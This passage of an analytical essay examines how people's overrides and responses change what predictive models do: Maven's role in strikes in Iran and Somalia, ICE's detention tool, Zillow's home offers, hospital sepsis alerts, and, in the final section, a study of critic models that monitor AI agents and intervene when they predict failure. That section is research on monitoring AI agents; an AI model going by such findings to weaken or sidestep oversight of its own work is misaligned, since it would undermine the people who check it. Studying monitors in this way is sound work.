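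Bloomberg's later account is compatible with much of this. Albergotti's sources explain where the error came from and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it, but both trace it to a bad record that people had failed to correct. They differ more over how much the trust in Maven mattered. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had ever promised one.

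Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from available analyses that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive in selecting the school.

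The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which it had not done by 26 November. President Trump has denied American responsibility, and Cooper has said only that the incident correlated with an American strike. The detailed accounts depend heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to blame a machine or another office. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military was to blame in any case, because it had failed to take all feasible precautions.

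The need for speed is a weak excuse for striking this target. Surprise did not require this strike, even if it may have required hundreds of others on the first day. Planners could have held back every site whose record nobody had recently checked against new images. If that had removed 50 of the 1,000 targets, the opening attack would have been 5% smaller.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system in comparable missions until independent reviewers have examined the data and the approval process. This makes sense when errors share a cause, because one wrong target then suggests that others from the same source may be wrong too. Commanders would object that a pause gives the enemy time to recover, and that an enemy could try to trigger one with false reports. Pausing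 only strikes on targets with equally old records would answer part of that objection. But even an immediate pause after the first reports from Minab would not have saved anyone already killed in the same wave of strikes.

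## Rules that override or reset the model's output

Hudson's proposal to suspend an AI system after grave civilian harm would be a policy override, because Maven could keep recommending targets but commanders could not strike them. Other overrides lead to more harm from the same predictions.

An override can change which responses to a flag are allowed, replace the model's output, or adjust that output to meet a business target.

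| Override | Case | What the model produced | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed response | American strikes in Somalia | Possible targets in drone footage | How sure commanders had to be before striking |
| Replaced output | Immigration detention in the United States | A rating of low risk | The recommendation that came with the rating |
| Adjusted output | Zillow's house purchases | An estimate of the price | The amount the company offered |

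A component evaluation can miss all three, because people make the change after the model has produced its output.

### A looser standard for strikes in Somalia

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The software reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. By then, the United States had spent more than a decade attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, and other armed groups there.

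Airwars counted alleged American strikes and the minimum number of civilians killed in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

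If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that calculation, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher death rate per strike. Applying the new death rate to the old number of strikes instead attributes 46 deaths to the number of strikes and 8 to the death rate. Either way, most of the increase came from striking more often.

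The higher toll per strike may be due to chance. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven (roughly nine of 64) to just over one in five (a little over 30 of 153). With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily appear even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is much too large to be due to chance.

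But the rules for striking also changed in 2017, before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

Loosening the standard has the same effect as lowering Lavender's threshold. Commanders can strike targets that analysts are less sure of, so a smaller share of the people attacked are correctly identified, even though the model is as accurate as before.

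The timing suggests that the new rules started the increase. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. If the two counts use the same definition, about two-thirds of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, mostly without Maven.

The software may still have contributed, since finding more targets faster was one of Maven's aims. The two changes could also have reinforced each other. If analysts find 100 candidates a year and the rules allow strikes on 20% of them, there are 20 strikes. Doubling either the number of candidates or the share that commanders may strike gives 40 strikes, and doubling both gives 80. Of the 60 additional strikes, 20 would have happened with the software alone and 20 with the new rules alone. The other 20 required both changes, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

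Separating the two in Somalia would at least require knowing which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. According to Airwars, the first strikes that the Pentagon publicly linked to Maven were in Iraq in 2024. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The lack of records also prevents anyone from showing that it increased harm. Palantir, which became the main technology partner after Google withdrew in 2018, calls the technology critical to protecting civilians in war.

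The official casualty figures don't help measure the harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than ten years. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes that year.

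Manson reports that the first Maven models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on footage from there. Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim. If he is right, the attack killed two civilians, but a test of detection accuracy would still count Maven's detection of the vehicle as a success.

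### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its software's output itself, whereas people in Somalia changed what they did with the output. Since 2013, ICE officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain an immigrant they have arrested. It rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and makes a recommendation. An officer and a supervisor make the final decision.

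The program originally had four possible recommendations: detain, detain but offer bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. It stopped recommending bond in February 2015 and release in June 2017. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) analysed more than 20,000 New York cases for a lawsuit against ICE. Before the 2017 change, the program had recommended release for 599 of the 874 people it rated low on both scales. Afterwards it recommended release for none of the 322 people it still rated low on both, so anyone who checked only the ratings would have missed the change.

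ICE told staff in an email that the tool's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's 2017 executive orders on immigration enforcement, according to *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), a brief by the detainees' lawyers. An ICE spokesman confirmed to Reuters in 2018 that the agency had removed the release option but said staff could override the tool, according to The Daily Dot.

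The yearly figures for people with low ratings on both scales show how far staff were already doing so:

| Year | People rated low on both scales | Tool recommended release | Released or offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 36 | 85% |
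| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 3 | 96% |

Detention more than doubled in 2015, when the tool was still recommending release for nearly two-thirds of this group. In 2017, it recommended release 148 times before the June change, but officers released or offered bond to only 36 people all year, so they must have overruled at least three-quarters of that year's release recommendations. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after June 2017 would attribute to the software a trend that people had already started.

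*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) isolates the software's effect better by looking for a sudden shift in decisions on 5 June 2017, the date of the change. Slower trends in enforcement should be about the same just before and after that date, so a sudden shift is probably due to the software. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

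The change halved releases even though officers could still overrule the tool. They had overruled its release recommendations well over half the time, but they almost never overruled a recommendation to detain. After June 2017, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten, and officers disagreed only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone.

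ICE made other changes on the same day, and Hausman could not separate their effects. The tool began referring two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors and scoring some people more harshly. According to Belsher and colleagues, people who had entered the country unlawfully used to get 14 risk points if they entered after 2014, none if they entered earlier, and one if the date was unknown. The new version appears to have given all of them 14 points, and 10 were enough for a "high risk" rating. This change was inside the model, so a test of the ratings could have detected it. Evans and Koulish, who obtained the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that it had always followed political preferences more than risk.

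Referral to a supervisor did little to protect low-risk people in New York. In 2018, ICE's risk assessment tool left 144 of the 163 low-risk cases there to a supervisor, although Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* suggests that the tool always recommended detention by then. ICE detained 158 of the 163 people without bond.

ICE denied having a policy against release. A senior official in its New York office told the court that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or a pending charge, and that more people were missing hearings after release. This could explain a high detention rate overall, but it is a weaker explanation for detaining people whom the agency's own tool rated as neither dangerous nor likely to abscond. The judge's ruling, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion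 for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020), ordered the office to stop using stricter practices than it had used before June 2017.

The parties settled in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required ICE to remind its officers that release was always available case by case and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". The reminder had no visible effect. According to Newsday, the office released 0.8% of the people covered and set bond for 0.4% between the settlement and February 2025. The same judge ruled that ICE was violating the agreement.

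The detention rate also makes the tool harder to check. Testing whether people rated low-risk really are low-risk requires observing what they do when free. After June 2017, ICE released or offered bond to only 12 of the 322 people with low ratings in New York. Any figure for the tool's accuracy would have to be based on those 12 or on people released under the earlier policy.

### Higher bids at Zillow

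The American property website Zillow shows an estimated price, called the Zestimate, for most homes in the country. In 2018 it began buying homes, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. In early 2021 it started using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some homes.

Zillow put the Zestimate's median error at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for off-market homes, meaning that half of the off-market homes sold for within 6.9% of the estimate. The 6.9% figure is more relevant here because estimates for listed homes draw on the seller's asking price, which lowers their error.

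Zillow wanted to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival. According to press reports from November 2021 and a later shareholder lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, managers raised offers above the figures from the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts as part of an internal drive called Project Ketchup. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. That November it closed its home-buying business, wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It lost about $880 million on buying and selling homes that year.

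Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different reason, saying that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than expected. The Zestimate's error rate does not measure that difficulty, because the Zestimate estimates today's price, and Zillow needed to know what a home would sell for several months later.

A rival explanation is that sellers mainly accepted offers that were too high. Owners know about problems such as a damp basement or noisy neighbours, and they can turn down a low offer and sell to somebody else. A buyer can therefore overpay on average even if its estimates are right on average.

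We can calculate the size of this effect under simple assumptions. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 1,000 homes worth $300,000 each. Its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a median size of 6.9%. Every owner knows exactly what their home is worth and accepts any offer of at least that much.

| Added to the estimate | Median error of the estimate | Offers accepted | Average overpayment per home bought | Total overpayment |
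|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% | 50% | 8.2% | $12.2 million |
| 3% | 6.9% | 62% | 9.4% | $17.3 million |
| 6% | 6.9% | 72% | 10.8% | $23.3 million |

If the company adds nothing to the model's estimate, it overpays by 8.2% on the homes it buys. Adding 3% wins it nearly a quarter more homes and increases the total overpayment by two-fifths, while the model's error rate doesn't change. The real effect was surely smaller, since Zillow inspected homes and charged fees, and some sellers will accept a lower price for a quick sale. But managers who wanted more homes raised offers when a buyer who understood the problem would have offered less than its own estimate.

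No one can tell from the public figures how much of the loss came from each cause. Opendoor was buying in a similar market and reported no comparable write-down that quarter, which is evidence against blaming the market alone. But Opendoor lost heavily a year later, when prices fell, which supports Barton's point about forecasting.

### When overruling the model helps

People sometimes have information that is missing from the model's inputs. An officer who knew that the building in Minab was now a school should have overruled any system that recommended striking it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

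People see "broken legs", the rare facts that justify overriding a model, too often. American judges often use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and they overrule the scores freely. In one setting Hausman cites, judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the effects of such departures. This is hard mainly because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges dealt with similar groups of defendants. This let the researchers estimate how each judge's choices compared with following the algorithm.

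90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 people, 10% of whom would go on to miss a hearing or commit a crime. A judge who overrules it for 100 of them, chosen at random, prevents 10 of those cases and needlessly detains 90 people. A judge with useful information who overrules it equally often might prevent 40 and needlessly detain 60. Most of the second judge's detentions are still needless, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless detention does.

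Banning overrides would remove the mistakes of the 90% along with the better judgement of the 10%. A court could instead require judges to write down which fact the score had left out. ICE's experience suggests that this would not be enough. Under the 2020 injunction, officers had to fill in a worksheet explaining each decision. Nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets, according to testimony quoted by Belsher and colleagues, and an ICE official said that nothing else about the process had changed.

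Unlike a judge's decision, a blanket rule like ICE's applies to everyone, so it adds no information about any one person. A blanket rule can still prevent harm by limiting the action. The near-certainty standard in Somalia was an override, since it stopped strikes on targets that were probably genuine. Indian courts have ruled that banks should hold only the disputed sum, which protects customers however the bank's model scored them.

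When such a rule seems to work, the model may get the credit. New Jersey began using risk scores in 2017 as part of a reform meant to reduce its reliance on cash bail. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then, but warn that the effects of a new tool are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms that often accompany it. Like ICE, New Jersey changed its rules and its software together, but it did so to release more people.

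## Medical predictions: alerts, staff capacity and treatment

Hospital staff may never open an alert, whereas a judge who overrules a risk score has at least seen it. A correct prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Sepsis alerts are among the best-studied examples, with published figures for nearly every step from the score to the patient's survival.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

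Alarm software typically rescores every patient from the electronic record, often every 15 minutes. When a score passes the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and decides whether to check on the patient. If they suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and other tests. Cultures usually take a day or more, so doctors often start antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria before they know which one, if any, is responsible.

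The harm from a false alarm depends on what staff do in response. If a nurse checks the patient and finds them well, the patient is not harmed, though the nurse's other patients wait a little longer. If a doctor starts broad antibiotics, the patient risks side effects for no benefit, and resistant bacteria become more likely to spread.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known sepsis alarm comes from Epic Systems, whose record software covers about half of American patients. Epic released the model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

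Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Their figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each case found. If they had reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

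Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught, so at most one alert in 38 could have led to earlier treatment for a patient who needed it. The model missed 67% of cases, but 60% of those patients got timely antibiotics anyway, which limited the harm.

Epic disputed the findings, partly over how to define sepsis. It had relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise. Epic also argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases.

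The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a deeper problem, found in a later study at the university. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders go into the record and raise the score, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor already thought.

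### What the revised model achieves

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site.

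At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the original. Staff would need to assess 4 to 8 patients to find each case, instead of 7 to 14. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit with no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in those cases. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

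A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. Dutta and colleagues tested the new model in the Mass General Brigham system, where the emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of the visits. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are much harder to tell apart. It also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

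In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model in two ways at the same hospitals near Boston. When they took one score per patient, the usual method, the AUC was 0.86. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

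The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it selects which score to count after the outcome is known. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues used a version that had not been retrained on local patients, and the retrained versions in the four-system study did better by a similar hourly standard (0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours). But the hourly figures are closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses receive alerts one at a time.

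None of these three studies measured whether patients did better because of the model.

### Ignored alarms and trusted mistakes

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who get many alerts to stop responding to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured it among 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

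Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit, and each additional reminder cuts that rate by 30%. The clinician would then accept an average of 0.56 reminders per visit when there are two, 0.59 when there are three, and 0.55 when there are four. Adding the fourth reminder would reduce the number accepted, even if that reminder was correct. Real clinicians won't follow this formula exactly, and acceptance may fall partly because complicated patients trigger many reminders that don't suit them.

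Repeated alerts are a particular problem with a model that rescores patients every 15 minutes, so many hospitals try to help staff by muting further alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The muting caused the entire drop, because the model's scores were the same in both tests. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and muting after that alarm can suppress a later alert that would have come at the right time.

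Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, is the opposite problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, about 76% with an ordinary AI model, and only 62% with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not prevent this drop.

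The absence of a sepsis alert may be more dangerous than an alert, because a doctor who expects the software to catch sepsis may look less closely at a patient without one. Some staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven in a similar way, expecting it to flag outdated records. The original Epic model gave no alert in two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the lack of an alert was poor reassurance.

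### When staff can answer 20 of 50 alerts

Even staff who take every alert seriously can run out of time. Suppose 16 patients a day develop sepsis in a group of hospitals. The model raises 50 alerts a day, 10 of them correct, and staff have time to answer 20. If they answer in no particular order, they reach on average four of the 16 patients with sepsis.

| Change | Alerts a day | Correct alerts | Alerts answered | Sepsis patients reached |
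|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Lower threshold | 80 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| More staff | 50 | 10 | 35 | 7 |
| Better model, same recall | 25 | 10 | 20 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall from 63% to 75%, yet staff reach fewer of the patients who need them, because the additional correct alerts come with 28 more false ones. If staff always answered the highest scores first, lowering the threshold would make no difference, because they would never get to the new alerts. Epic's advice to raise the threshold makes more sense because staff can't answer every alert.

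Accuracy still matters a great deal here. The better model in the last row finds no more cases than the old one, but staff using it reach twice as many patients because they waste less time. A hospital without enough staff to answer every alert should care more about precision than recall.

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital that uses a model predicting death within 12 months to choose which patients should discuss their wishes for future care. Limited staff time and patients going home before anyone reached them substantially reduced the model's net benefit. Following up with patients after discharge recovered some of the loss, and was likely to help more than adding the same capacity inside the hospital. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*,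 cite simulation research showing that a model's usefulness depends on staff routines, timing and resources as well as accuracy.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

When doctors do act on a prediction, they can harm patients in a way that makes the prediction look more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe this happening in a hypothetical cancer hospital that gave radiotherapy only to patients with a long predicted survival.

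Suppose the hospital has 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. At first it gives everyone radiotherapy, and after six months 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital then stops giving those patients radiotherapy, to spare them the side effects. Radiotherapy had helped them, and without it only 30 survive. It had done nothing for the patients with slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive as before.

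| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, slow-growing tumour | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive, fast-growing tumour | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy of predicting death for fast-growing tumours and survival for slow ones | 60% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die after the change, yet the model's accuracy and AUC both improve. With only two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. The first share rises from 58% to 70%, and the second from 63% to 70%.

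A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 30% and look well calibrated again. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example from intensive care. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with severe lung failure, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The excluded patients die, and the retrained model predicts a zero chance for that group. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will never learn this from its records, because none of them receive it.

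Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple case with two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody, and now uses the model to treat only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve treatment for the group with the better outlook, and treatment harms neither group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. But the new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting from it.

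The AUC can also rise when the policy is good, or fall when it is bad. These are the four possibilities if the treatment helps both groups:

| Before the model | With the model | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Rises | Harmful |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Rises | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Falls | Harmful |
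| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Falls | Beneficial |

The last row describes the result hospitals want from an alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop dangerously low blood pressure without treatment. If prompt treatment prevents this in 30 of them, only 10 of the 100 alerts look correct afterwards. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 10% because the alarm worked, and a hospital that looked only at precision might switch it off.

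Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain poor results like the Epic model's in 2021. It might explain a few of the false alarms, but it can't explain the 1,709 missed cases, since no alert prompted anyone to treat those patients.

Hospitals are more complicated than the proof assumes, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is introduced. In simulations with two groups, harmful prophecies also occurred when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. Both medical examples are hypothetical, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Doctors do use forecasts this way, though. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

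### Sepsis alarms that seem to help

Studies of several sepsis alarms have reported better care or fewer deaths. One of the largest is *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022). It covers 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody confirmed it in that time.

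This is moderate evidence at best. The study didn't randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, and doctors who confirm an alert quickly may be less busy or better at treating sepsis in general. The adjustment can't fully remove such differences. But a related study found that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, so they were still paying attention to them.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared results at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after they introduced another system, COMPOSER. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and staff followed the recommended treatment steps more often. Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that some alarms work, though anything else that changed at the hospitals around the same time could have contributed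 to the improvement.

A randomised trial that used the original Epic model gives better evidence. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to standard care or to care in which the alert also went to the doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. Over the next 28 days, they also spent more time alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). The trial covered one hospital and was too small to provide much evidence about deaths.

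The model that did badly at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. It may have predicted better there, since its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues later compared. But the alert also reached a pharmacist, who could get the drugs ready.

The strongest evidence comes from a much cruder score. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested an alert based on qSOFA, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Wards at five Saudi hospitals switched the alert on in a random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. Gut infections with *C. difficile*, a known risk of antibiotic treatment, became more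 common, but infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria became rarer.

The revised Epic model predicts sepsis better than qSOFA, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, but there is no comparable evidence that it saves lives. It might well save more lives than qSOFA if a hospital responded to both equally well, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

In all the successful systems, a particular person was expected to respond. At Duke University's hospital, for example, specialist nurses watched a dashboard called Sepsis Watch and phoned the doctors about patients at risk. None of the studies compared different responses to the same score, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from having someone assigned to respond. The revised Epic model's figures give some guidance on which responses are practical. It produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours, too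 many to page a doctor every time. Over a whole hospital stay the figure is four to eight, which a nurse keeping a watch list could manage.

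## Error detectors and safety filters on AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out a task in steps, for example by searching the web, reading the results and searching again. Because one early mistake can ruin all the later steps, some developers add a second model, called a critic, which monitors the agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. A false warning may lead the agent to abandon a correct answer, whereas a nurse who gets a false sepsis alert can look at the patient and carry on.

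In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether an accurate critic makes agents more successful. They trained a small language model as the critic, using 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs, each labelled by whether the run succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUC of 0.94.

The critic intervened when its estimated chance of failure was above 60%. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a "rollback"). In another, the software left the action in place and sent the agent a short message saying that it might fail and should reconsider. The researchers ran both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones. They tested all four combinations on three agents and three sets of tasks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require facts from several sources), GAIA (30 harder research tasks)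 and ALFWorld (202 chores in a simulated home).

| Tasks | Agent | Success without the critic | Best result with the critic | Worst result with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
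| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The critic helped only with the chores, which the agents nearly always failed anyway. Only Qwen's gain there was statistically clear. On the other two sets, no version beat leaving the agent alone. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, but MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on both sets.

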